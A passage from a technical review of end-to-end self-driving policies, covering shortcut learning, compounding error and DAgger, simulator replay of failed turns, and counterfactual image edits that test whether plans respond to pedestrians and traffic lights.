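The small network then has to infer the operator's whole action from the images, usually from only a few takeovers. Guo, Dong and colleagues prove that this training problem has the same solutions as imitating the operator from scratch. Copying the car ahead, by contrast, produces an error in every recording where the car is first to reach the light, so a network can lower its loss by learning about the light.

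With enough takeovers, the small network could still learn to reproduce the operator, so the proof doesn't mean that it must end up behaving badly. But it loses the large model's ability, which was the reason for adding only a small correction.

They solve this by withholding $a_b$ from the small network. On a real socket-insertion task, success rose from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data. The 10.0% is for the large model without correction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding $a_b$. The argument would apply to driving if a developer trained a correction network on safety drivers' takeovers and gave it the original plan as input. It doesn't apply to an ordinary policy that learns directly from human driving.

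### Training remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading input. When Li and colleagues removed ego status entirely, VAD's average distance from the human path rose from 0.37 to 1.25 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 1.09%. UniAD's average distance rose from 0.46 to 1.03 metres. These figures probably overstate the harm, because a model can score well on this test by using the shortcut that the change removes. But a car needs to know its speed to judge when to brake.

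Removing the speed input may not stop a policy from relying on its speed, since video also reveals motion. Cercola and colleagues tested VaVAM, a video-based policy that receives no ego status. It collided as often as Alpamayo in the same simulated scenes, and it left the road in most runs. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what removing ego status from Alpamayo would do.

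A milder option is dropout, which hides the input at random during training so that the network can't always depend on it. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, dropout helped in two simple control tasks but in only one of three video games. Their own method trains one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then tries different subsets to find the best one. It needed only tens of trial runs in the simple tasks, but on a real road, each trial of a wrong subset could cause a crash.

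Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well, which encourages it to use visual cues such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck.

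Wen and colleagues trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that prediction difficult. The previous action is often also the correct next action, so removing all information about it would remove information the policy needs. They therefore gave the second network the correct next action as well, so that the policy had to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action didn't already provide.

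Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues point out in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that fixing inertia can cause collisions, because a car that sets off more readily also hits more things. Their method compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values improve predictions of the car's speed. It kept two, and cut inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% in CARLA. The selection still relies on prediction from recordings, so it identifies causes only if the 128 variables leave out nothing that matters. Reducing the policy's input to two variables could also easily discard the colour of a traffic light.

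Holtz and colleagues give the clearest recent example of a planner that drives better with less input. Its input is a grid of features representing the surroundings from above.

| Input to the planner | Success on Bench2Drive | Average waypoint error |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 100 × 100 cells | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| Sides masked during testing only | 41.4% | 1.45 m |
| Sides masked, cells merged 4 × 4 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
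| Sides masked, cells merged 5 × 5 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

With the full grid, the planner gave strong weight to isolated distant spots, many of them hidden or irrelevant. Holtz and colleagues suspect that it had memorised landmarks. The most direct evidence is that the same trained network drove better when the sides of the grid were masked during testing. The gain from merging cells could also come from the shorter input being easier to learn from. Merging too many cells made driving worse, and a mask that suits CARLA's maps could hide cross traffic at a wide junction. The open-loop error hardly changed between the first three rows, so it would not have revealed the improvement.

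Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the training target instead of the input. They argue that human paths vary for reasons, such as driving style, that nothing in the scene explains. Their method replaces the human's waypoints with nearby points on the lane's centre line and penalises plans that overlap with other vehicles' predicted positions. It reached a 48.64% success rate on Bench2Drive. But a centre line doesn't show when to stop, so this target adds no training signal for using traffic lights.

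Spencer and colleagues propose keeping the recordings but changing their weights. They run the policy in a simulator to estimate how often it encounters each situation, then divide this by how often the expert encountered it to get the weight. In the traffic-light example, first arrivals make up 3% of the recorded red lights but 60% of red lights on quiet roads, so each recorded first arrival would get a weight of $0.60/0.03 = 20$. The policy that copies the car ahead would then score 40% instead of 97% on the training data, so training would strongly favor a policy that uses the light.

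Reweighting needs a simulator that reproduces the situations the policy will meet, and it can't add weight to situations missing from the recordings. With only 30 first arrivals, each given a weight of 20, the network might also memorise those junctions. A developer would have to test the retrained policy at junctions outside the training data, with a red light and no other car in sight.

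## Errors that build up as the car drives, and how controlled replay finds them

A policy can plan well from every position a human driver reached and still drive badly, because once it controls the car, it must plan from positions its own earlier plans produced. If it steers a degree too far, the next camera image comes from an angle that the recordings barely cover, and the next plan is likely to be a little worse. This process, called compounding error, underlies the covariate-shift explanation that Spencer and colleagues defend. Open-loop tests miss it because they reset the car to the human driver's position at every recorded frame.

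### Why mistakes can grow with the square of the time

Suppose a policy makes $T$ decisions on a drive and, in situations the expert would reach, chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic limit on the damage:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a drive, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and each step costs between 0 and 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the $T^2$ factor. The policy makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it gets all the remaining $T-t+1$ steps wrong. Summing over all $t$ gives an expected number of wrong steps of roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ when mistakes are rare.

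Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. If it never recovers from a mistake, it averages about 19 wrong decisions in 20 seconds and about 70 in 40 seconds. If it always recovers at the next step, it averages 0.2 in 20 seconds and 0.4 in 40.

The bound is a worst case. It uses only the error rate in the expert's situations and assumes nothing about how the policy behaves elsewhere, so it must allow for a policy that never recovers. Real policies often do recover, and then errors grow much more slowly.

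*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can avoid errors that grow with the square of the number of steps. The network must be able to represent the expert exactly, use the same parameters at every step and train on the logarithmic loss. The expert must also do the same thing every time in the same situation, which human drivers don't. If the expert varies, this quadratic growth returns unless mistakes are easy to recover from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially however long the demonstrations are. Engineers therefore can't use the theory to predict how fast errors will grow in a particular car.

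### Training on the policy's own states

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. Developers train a policy on the expert's recordings, let it drive, and ask the expert what to do in each situation it gets into. They add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

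$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error any one policy can reach on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the damage grows only in proportion to $T$. An expert can easily bring back a car that is 20 centimetres off its line, but not one that is already in front of a crossing lorry. In such cases $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the square returns.

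Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. Extra laps by the human expert did not help a policy trained by ordinary imitation, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

DAgger corrects only the mistakes that the expert's answers address. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane and follows other cars but can't turn at junctions. The expert was a program with access to the map, which supplied a path back to the lane but never told the car to slow down. In 433 test scenes, failures from leaving the road or route fell from 56 to 16, while at-fault front collisions stayed at 15. Teaching a policy to stop at red lights this way would require an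 expert that knows the light's colour and tells the car to brake.

Many policies get no such training. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) notes that well-known vision-language-action models, including SimLingo, still train mainly on fixed recordings.

### Replaying a failure one change at a time

An engineer can look for compounding error by driving the failed scene again in a simulator. In November 2026, Gao, Gao and colleagues used this method in *LaWanle* to study why leading driving models fail simple turns. Their procedure would suit many other failures.

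The first step is to reproduce the event with the same network and starting conditions. Many policies use earlier camera frames as well as the latest one, so the replay needs to include those too. Gao and colleagues started the car shortly before a junction and compared the outcome with that of the full drive. The outcomes matched in 10 of 12 cases when the network first received two seconds of earlier driving, but in only 7 to 9 of 12 when it did not.

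Next, the engineer repeats the run with the intervention software installed but changing nothing. In the AlpaSim simulator, this reproduced all 44 stored runs exactly. HUGSIM, another simulator, originally had a controller that stopped calculating after 0.05 seconds of real time, so a busy computer could change how the car drove. If a policy chooses its plans partly at random, the engineer has to fix the random seed or compare failure rates over many runs, with confidence intervals.

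The engineer waits until then to change one thing, such as the car's heading, its speed or when the route command arrives. Each change needs a control, which is another change of similar size that should make no difference. Finally, the engineer corrects the policy's plan before the controller receives it.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The unchanged repeat ends differently | Chance or computer timing affects the outcome, so a single changed run proves little |
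| The policy plans well from the human's positions but not from its own | Errors have built up during the drive |
| The plan was right, but the car did not follow it | A control fault |
| The failure disappears when only the images change | A perception fault, or reliance on something irrelevant in the image |
| A corrected plan succeeds | The controller can do the manoeuvre, so the fault is in perception or planning |
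| A corrected plan also fails | The correction came too late, missed the real fault, or asked for too much from the controller |

Correcting the plan can't show whether perception or planning caused an error, because both happen before the plan exists. To tell them apart, the engineer has to hold the car's position fixed and change the images. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this by showing policies the same situations in a different simulator's visual style. The plans became much worse, and adjusting the network's internal features to the new style recovered much of the loss. However, the paper attributes most of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results to the training objective, which scores a plan several seconds long although the car follows only its beginning before planning again.

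Control faults are easy to mistake for planning faults. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a plan can score well in an open-loop test and still contain waypoints that the controller can't follow, mostly in the middle of the path. *Lao Siji* reports that when a plan required more braking than the brakes could deliver, the simulator's controller tried to match the planned positions by steering, and the car spun. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes when the controller received the policy's plans unmodified. A policy that detects a red light late and plans a hard stop could fail in the same way, even though stopping was the right decision.

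### What a rebuilt scene can get wrong

The simulators AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey rebuild real streets from recordings and render what the cameras would see from wherever the policy drives. *FlowSim* (2026) points out that such reconstructions fit one recorded path, so the simulator has to extrapolate once the car leaves it. Compounding error also takes the car off that path, so a bad plan there may result from a badly rendered image.

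Gao and colleagues checked for this by giving a model called garage real and rendered frames from the same positions. It planned wrongly on 4 or 5 of the 182 frames with both kinds of frame. But these were the human driver's positions, where the rendering should be at its best. *Instant NuRec* (2026) tested five policy configurations in two reconstructions of 140 scenes and got the same ranking both times. This is reassuring for choosing between policies, but the outcome of a single scene could still change, and both reconstructions could share an error.

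Replayed traffic causes other problems because it doesn't react. *Lao Siji* gives the example of a car that stops on time but sets off late, so the recorded car behind drives into it. In 31 of the 35 at-fault front collisions for which the human's timing was known, the paper's policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds, so it met cross traffic that the human never had to deal with. If a simulator also replays traffic lights by the clock, a car that arrives two seconds early may meet a different colour than the human did.

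Two of the three simulators are of little use for testing behavior at red lights. HUGSIM stores no traffic-light states, and only 10 of AlpaSim's 433 scenes include mapped lights.

### The 269 turns

LaWanle contains 269 turns of roughly 90 degrees: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. The human driver in the recording took every turn. Gao and colleagues tested six published models and the openpilot-based policy. A turn counts as failed if the car leaves the road, causes a collision, goes the wrong way, stalls or never reaches the junction.

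Four of the six published models have NAVSIM scores, and they succeed in 86–95% of turns there. In closed loop, the same four pass only 9–68%, under a looser rule. All six average 36% in closed loop, and the best result for any of them on one simulator is 68%. The recorded human drives pass 88–100%.

NAVSIM turns are easier partly because about half of the samples begin with the car already turning, and nearly every policy continues a turn that the human has started. Planning from the human's positions also helps the models. On AlpaSim turns, garage's plans left a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames inside a junction when the car was where the human had been. This rose to 12% when garage drove on from its own positions, as expected if errors compound.

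On Odyssey, four of the seven policies pass 87–91% of straight stretches but 33–56% of turns. They make small errors on straight roads too, but correct them.

To find where the turns go wrong, Gao and colleagues drove every HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23–41% of turns had both passing and failing starts. In these turns, the passing and failing runs hardly differed on the approach to the junction, where the failing car's heading was further from the human driver's than the passing car's about half the time. Five metres after the junction, it was further off 82% of the time.

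### Turning the car by four degrees

This pattern suggested that small heading errors inside the junction caused the failures. To test this, Gao and colleagues chose turns that a model normally passes and rotated the car on the spot as it entered the junction. As a control, they moved the car five centimetres sideways instead. The table shows how many turns then failed.

| Change to the car | garage, AlpaSim | openpilot-based policy, AlpaSim | WA-JEPA, HUGSIM |
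|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Rotated 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A four-degree error in one direction can therefore make a model fail a turn it would otherwise pass. The result is clearest for WA-JEPA, a planner built on a model that predicts how the scene will develop. The counts for garage are too small to give a precise rate. In all three cases, most turns are still passed after the rotation.

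The five-centimetre shift is a weak control for the size of the disturbance, because the four-degree rotation is much larger in effect. A car that holds a four-degree error for ten metres ends up 0.7 metres off its line. The shift does show that interrupting the drive doesn't itself cause failures, but it doesn't show that position errors are harmless.

### Correcting the plan

The reverse experiment used turns that the models had failed. Gao and colleagues measured how far the car's heading was from the human's path and rotated each plan to compensate before it reached the controller. The typical correction was small, 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. In the control condition, they rotated the plan by the same angle but in a random direction.

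| Correction to the plan | garage, AlpaSim | openpilot-based policy, AlpaSim | Three models, Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 7 of 10 rescued | 9 of 19 | 20 of 42 |
| Heading and sideways position | 6 of 10 | 9 of 19 | 17 of 42 |
| Same angle, random direction | 0 of 10 | 2 of 19 | 1 of 42 |

Correcting the heading rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while the random control rescued 3. This is strong evidence that the direction of the correction matters, and that the rescues didn't come from merely disturbing a bad plan. It also shows that the controller could complete the rescued turns when given a better plan.

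The experiment doesn't show why the plans lacked the correction. The network may have estimated the car's angle to the road wrongly, or estimated it correctly but steered back too little. Correcting towards the human's path would help in both cases, and with many other causes of drift, because the engineer is supplying what the plans lacked. About half of the failed turns still failed with the correction.

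### What the turn experiments leave open

Gao and colleagues also tested several common explanations for the failed turns. Giving the turn command earlier rescued 2 of 20 failed turns for the model DrivoR and none of 19 for UniAD. Planning more often rescued 3 of 12 for garage, no better than the control's 4 of 12. They couldn't rule out excessive entry speed as a cause of some failures, because limiting the openpilot-based policy to the human's entry speed rescued 5 of 17 turns, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

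Sensitivity to a heading error depends on the controller as well as the network. When a controller that works like AlpaSim's replaced the original on Odyssey, the openpilot-based policy drove only 6 turns cleanly out of 12 that it had previously driven cleanly. After an outward rotation, however, it drove 9 turns cleanly with the new controller, compared with 5 with the original. This test covered only one version of one policy.

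DrivoR often drives straight where it should turn. When Gao and colleagues lowered the reported speed to 2 m/s, it took 63 of 110 turns it had previously missed, and 33 of those runs passed. Raising the reported speed by the same amount produced one pass. DrivoR apparently follows the turn command mainly at low speed, another case of ego status influencing the plan too much.

Training experiments give further evidence about compounding error. DAgger raised the openpilot-based policy's pass rate on AlpaSim from 51% to 76%, and leaving out the samples from the policy's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on the three simulators. The researchers then tried to fix the heading problem by pushing the car off its line at junctions and training the policy to return. The retrained policy handled 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long without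 the new data. But it did not improve on ordinary turns in any simulator, and on HUGSIM it scored about 17 percentage points lower than the control.

Part of the reason was that the retrained policy had learned a new shortcut. It relied heavily on the route line, which on Odyssey often lies outside the correct lane. The policy drove 2 of 12 test turns cleanly with that line and 11 of 12 with an accurate one. An engineer who had tested the policy only with artificial pushes would have concluded that the repair worked.

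### The red lights on Odyssey

In LaWanle, running a red light does not count as failing a turn. Gao and colleagues counted red-light violations separately on Odyssey, using one run of each policy except Alpamayo 1.5. The six policies they checked ran 32–59% of the red lights they met. Garage had the lowest rate, with 18 of 57, and AutoVLA the highest, with 32 of 54. The openpilot-based policy ran 27 of 64.

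These rates are much higher than you would expect from planners' near-perfect traffic-light scores on NAVSIM, but those scores also count scenes without a red light. The Odyssey rates may not carry over to real roads, especially if the rebuilt lights are harder to see than real ones.

Gao and colleagues did not diagnose the red-light violations. Their rotation and plan-correction experiments concern steering, and are no evidence that a heading error made the cars run red lights. The openpilot-based policy was never trained to slow down, which is one plausible cause of its violations, but nobody has tested this.

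The same replay method could narrow down the causes. For AutoVLA, an engineer would start with the 32 violations, check that the car actually crossed the line on red in each one, and keep those that an unchanged run reproduces. The engineer would then give the policy the recorded camera frames instead of the rendered ones. If the policy now plans to stop, the rendered images are probably at fault.

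The engineer could then place the car where the human driver was just before braking, at the same speed. Starting before the braking matters because in later frames the car is already slowing, and the policy may just continue to slow. If the policy plans a stop from there but not after driving the approach itself, the engineer can vary the car's speed, position and arrival time separately to find which one matters.

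Correcting the plan needs a different design from the one for turns, because replacing the whole plan with a stop at the line would prevent nearly every violation as long as the brakes work. Success would only rule out the controller as the cause. The engineer could learn more by making the car brake at 3 m/s² for half a second, which takes 1.5 m/s off its speed, and then letting the policy drive again. As a control, the engineer would apply the same braking at the same junction with a green light.

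| After the brief braking at red | After the brief braking at green | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps slowing | Speeds up again | The light affects the plan, but too weakly or too late to start the braking |
| Keeps slowing | Keeps slowing | The policy is continuing its own recent motion |
| Speeds up again | Speeds up again | The light has little effect on the plan |

The other cars have to move the same way in both runs, or a difference in the policy's driving may be a response to them. Recorded cars may hit the policy's car if it stops where the human driver didn't, so the engineer should check whether it stops before the line and ignore what happens behind it.

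If the car speeds up again in both runs, moving the car or correcting its plan can't show whether the network missed the light or detected it but didn't use it. To find out, the engineer has to edit the light in the camera images or examine the network's activations.

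## Testing with edited inputs

An engineer can test whether a plan depends on a traffic light by changing the light's colour in the camera images and running the policy again. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit. The policy's other inputs must stay the same, including the car's speed, its recent motion and the route command, and so must any random seed, as in a simulator replay. The method does not require access to the network's activations, so it works on any policy that the engineer can feed images.

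### How far the plan moves

*Beyond the Leaderboard* measures the effect of an edit as the average distance between two plans:

$$\bar{D}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \lVert X_t - Y_t \rVert$$

Here $X_t$ and $Y_t$ are the positions the two plans give for the car at time $t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ covers 2.5 seconds in 0.1-second steps. The plan for the original image is $X^O$, the plan after an edit that should matter is $X^R$, and the plan after an edit that should not matter is $X^N$. The displacement $F$ is the distance between $X^O$ and $X^R$, and $I$ is the distance between $X^O$ and $X^N$.

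The two numbers need to be read together. If changing a light from red to green moves the plan by 3 metres and repainting a shop sign moves it by 0.2 metres, the plan probably depends on the light. If repainting the sign also moves the plan by 3 metres, the policy may be reacting to any change in the image. A low $I$ is not enough by itself, because a policy that ignores its cameras would have one too.

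*CausalDriveBench* sorts objects into three classes, which helps in choosing the irrelevant edit. An object is active if removing it would change what the car is doing, dormant if it doesn't matter now but could within half a second, and a distractor if it is neither. In the benchmark's example, a green light is active, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk is dormant, and a car parked on the shoulder is a distractor. Distractors make the best controls, because a careful driver might slow a little for a dormant object like the pedestrian.

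One control edit is rarely enough for a single scene. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) deleted road users one at a time from the objects that a planner called SparseDrive had detected. On average, road users that could physically affect the car influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as those that could not. But in some frames, deleting an irrelevant road user moved the plan as far as deleting a real cause did. Someone investigating one violation has only a few frames, so they should try many control edits. If changing the light has no special effect, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of moving the plan further than all of 19 comparable control edits.

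### Earlier tests with removed and added objects

Well before the current policies, engineers tested driving networks by altering road images with tools such as DeepTest and DeepRoad. In this approach, which they called metamorphic testing, the tester doesn't need to know the correct plan, only how it should change when the image is edited. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive these expected changes from German and Californian traffic rules. For example, a car approaching an intersection should slow down if the tester adds a red light.

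In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) removed road users from video to explain why a driver had stopped. They trained a network to predict "Stop" or "Go", removed one road user at a time, and picked the one whose removal produced the highest score for "Go". This method identified the right road user in 92.9% of congestion scenes but only 35.7% of scenes with a crossing pedestrian. They did not evaluate the method on stops for red lights or signs.

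### The Check-Up

*Beyond the Leaderboard* presents the Check-Up, the largest recent test of this kind on complete driving policies. The researchers ran it on six released policies without retraining them. LTF and DiffusionDrive use a front camera and ego status, and DiffusionDriveV2 adds a laser scanner. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models.

The main test used 246 real NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. In each scene, the researchers deleted the pedestrian from the image and filled the gap with plausible background. For DiffusionDriveV2, they also deleted the laser points. For the irrelevant edit, they made the image look more like night by darkening it, reducing its colour, tinting it blue and adding grain.

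They checked the edits with a separate object detector. It found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian removed, and in 89.9% of the night-style images. To measure the effect of traces left by editing, they pasted patches of filled-in background onto empty road. These patches had 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian, so traces account for only a small part of $F$.

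### Fifteen real avoidances in 787 cases

A plan can move a long way without avoiding the pedestrian, so the researchers counted a response as avoidance only if the plan moved at least 0.5 metres and the move added at least 0.5 metres of clearance from the pedestrian's recorded path. Where they had a night-style plan to compare, $F$ also had to exceed $I$.

At the recorded speeds, 35 of 1,476 cases (246 scenes for each of six policies) qualified. This low count is weak evidence, because the car was standing still in most of the scenes and had no need to react. So the researchers reran every scene with the reported speed set to 4 and 8 m/s, and kept only cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. The policies avoided the pedestrian in 15 of these 787 cases (1.9%).

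The half-metre thresholds don't explain the result, because in these cases the median clearance changed by at most 0.03 metres for any policy and the median planned distance by at most 0.08 metres. The plans also weren't already stopping for something else, such as a second pedestrian. If they had been, they would have stayed clear with the first pedestrian removed, and the case would not have counted.

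The researchers also profiled the policies on 236 frames from nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. A collision in this table means the plan ran into the pedestrian's recorded path at a reported speed of 8 m/s.

| Policy | Planned distance, human = 1 | Effect of removal, night effect = 1 | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
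| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Making the pedestrian visible to the policy changed the collision rate by at most 3.9 percentage points, and SimLingo and AutoVLA collided more often when the pedestrian was visible. DiffusionDrive has few collisions partly because its planned paths cover only half the distance a human would drive.

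The comparison with the night-style edit is easy to overinterpret because that edit alters every pixel, while removing a pedestrian alters a small patch. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made similar edits and measured their effect on image encoders, which turn an image into features before any planning. In DINOv2, a widely used encoder, removing the car ahead or adding a pedestrian changed the features 0.43 times as much as switching to night or rain. In a policy built on such an encoder, the night edit would therefore change the features much more than the pedestrian edit, even before planning began.

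All six policies are too sensitive to lighting. Three planned to drive faster in the dark, DiffusionDrive by 37%. But a ratio below 1 doesn't show that a policy ignores pedestrians, and the clearance results are much better evidence for that.

### Limits of the Check-Up

The Check-Up is an open-loop test, so each result is one plan made at one moment. A car on the road plans again several times a second and might brake later. At 8 m/s it needs 10.7 metres to stop with ordinary braking of 3 m/s², but only 4.6 metres with hard braking of 7 m/s². A policy that reacts late could still stop for some of these pedestrians, so the 1.9% can't be converted into a collision rate. For Alpamayo, however, the closed-loop test by Cercola and colleagues found a similar problem, with the car often braking too little to avoid a stopped vehicle.

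All but 53 of the 787 cases also combine real images with a false speed. A policy may have learned that a view from a standing car goes with zero speed, and could plan oddly when the two don't match. In the 53 cases that used the recorded speed, the policies avoided the pedestrian once. That is again 1.9%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator and may never have learned to recognise real pedestrians well, so its results are little guide to how it would drive in CARLA. Simulator training can't explain the central result for the other five policies, whose training data included NAVSIM or related recordings. But on the nuScenes frames, LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were also outside their training domain, and the researchers had to crop the images to fit these planners' input shape. The table is therefore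 weaker evidence about those three and SimLingo than about AutoVLA and Alpamayo.

To test whether such findings carry over to a new place, the researchers wrote down seven predictions based on the Boston frames before computing any results for the nuScenes frames from Singapore. Four held. For example, the ranking of policies by planned distance carried over, but many exact values did not. The number of frames needed also varies widely. Fourteen were enough to show that lighting affected every policy more than the pedestrian did, but measuring a policy's response to danger takes hundreds.

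### The equivalent test for a red light

Gagvani and colleagues have come closest to this test for traffic lights. They changed 193 lights from green to red and 95 from red to green, keeping the car's past motion and route command fixed. In one example, the plan changed from driving on to stopping fully. They used the edits mainly to identify internal features, and gave examples of how the edits affected plans.

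An engineer investigating why a car ran a red light should start with a frame from the same junction in which the policy planned to stop. In the frame where the car ran the light, the plan is already to drive on, so turning the light green can't move the plan any further towards driving on.

Suppose the car is 32 metres from the stop line, travelling at 10 m/s and slowing. The lights for its own lane and the neighbouring lane are both red, and another car is waiting at the line. The policy plans to travel 24 metres in the next four seconds, compared with the 40 metres the car would cover at a steady speed. The engineer first removes the waiting car from the image, because even a good policy would stay behind it if the light were green. All later edits start from this image.

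This table gives invented results for five policies. Each number is the change in planned distance in metres, and a positive number means the car drives further.

| Edit | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting car removed | +3 | +16 | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| Own light changed to green | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +9 |
| Own light removed | +8 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +8 |
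| Neighbouring lane's light changed to green | 0 | 0 | +12 | 0 | +9 |
| Past motion changed from slowing to steady | +1 | 0 | +1 | +15 | +2 |
| Red shop sign of the same size changed to green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +8 |

Policy A uses the right light. It gains 3 metres when the waiting car disappears because it can now pull up to the line.

Policy B was copying the waiting car, and it drives through the red light once that car is removed. The zeros below don't show that it always ignores lights, because it was already planning to drive on and the plan had no room to change. The engineer would have to test it again in a scene where it stops with no car ahead, if such a scene exists.

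Policy C follows the neighbouring lane's light, and policy D continues its own recent motion. To edit the motion, the engineer has to change speed, acceleration and past positions together. Gagvani and colleagues did this by running each image with two artificial histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving at a constant 5.96 m/s.

Policy E responds almost as strongly to a shop sign as to its own light. Without the last row, an engineer might have concluded that the policy uses traffic lights. The sign should match the light in size, brightness and approximate position, and the engineer should repeat this control with other objects.

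Removing the light is the hardest edit to interpret, because a junction without lights may also call for caution. If the planned path then continues through the junction, the red light was probably causing the stop. If the planned path still stops, the policy may need a green light to proceed, or it may be treating the junction as one without signals.

The engineer can then return to the frame of the violation. If the neighbouring lane had a green light, changing that light to red should make policy C stop. If the change has no effect, the engineer can make the car's own red light larger and brighter. If the policy then plans to stop, this suggests that the original light was too small or dim for the network to use.

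### Traces and failed edits

Changing a traffic light from red to green means switching one lamp off and another on. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) reports that every editor tested on vehicle lights was worse at switching a light off than on. If an edit leaves a faint red glow beside the new green lamp, even a good policy could stay stopped. Adding objects is also less reliable than removing them. In *TrafficImag* (2026), which used roadside traffic scenes, the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals and 76.7% of insertions.

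An object can also leave evidence outside its own outline. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* excluded scenes where a car had been erased but its red taillight glare was still visible. For the same paper, five people rated three removal tools on a five-point scale. The best tool, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, and the others averaged 3.40 and 3.65. At a junction, the engineer would look for red reflections on wet road or on other cars.

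An engineer can check the colour of an edited light with a separate traffic-light detector that is known to be reliable. This reverses the method in *TigAug* (2025), which edits lights in real images to test whether a detector's output changes with the edit. People still need to look at the whole image, because a traffic-light detector won't detect other damage. When Gagvani and colleagues added a stop sign to one scene, the editing tool also warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

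They also list clear edits that barely changed the plan among their failure cases. In an investigation, those cases need to be counted, because a sound edit that leaves the plan unchanged is evidence that the policy doesn't use the edited object. Discarding such cases would make any policy appear responsive.

### Scenes that could not happen

Even a visually flawless edit can produce a junction where the light and the traffic contradict each other. If the engineer turns the car's light green while cross traffic is moving, a good policy may wait, which would look like a failure to respond to the light. If the edit instead adds a red light by the roadside, as in the AutoMT example, it may not be clear that the light applies to the car's lane.

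Engineers can check for this using recordings of real light changes. Suppose a car is stopped at the front of the queue when its light turns green. The engineer edits the last red frame to show green and compares the resulting plan with the plan for the first real green frame. The car's position and motion are almost identical in both frames, so the plans should be too. If the policy sets off only for the real green light, something is probably wrong with the edited image.

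Testing a policy with several cameras requires the same edit in every image that shows the light, including earlier frames if the policy uses them. Otherwise one image can show a red light while another shows a green one, and the result has no clear meaning. The Check-Up edited only the front-camera images and left out frames in which another camera also showed the pedestrian. The study that excluded taillight glare edited all the views and needed 1,332 masks to remove 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5.

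### Several reasons to stop

Li, Chan and Chen noted in 2020 that a red light and a stopped car ahead can each be enough to stop the policy. Changing only one of them at a time could then make it seem that neither matters. Testing all four combinations of red or green light, with and without the car, solves this problem.

Other cars' brake lights can also be a cue. *Making the World React Realistically* tested driving policies in 288 simulated scenarios, with and without working brake lights and turn signals on other vehicles. The lights changed the policies' driving in about a quarter of the scenarios. If cars in the next lane are braking for their own red light, the engineer may need to edit their brake lights as well.

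### Plans that move the wrong way

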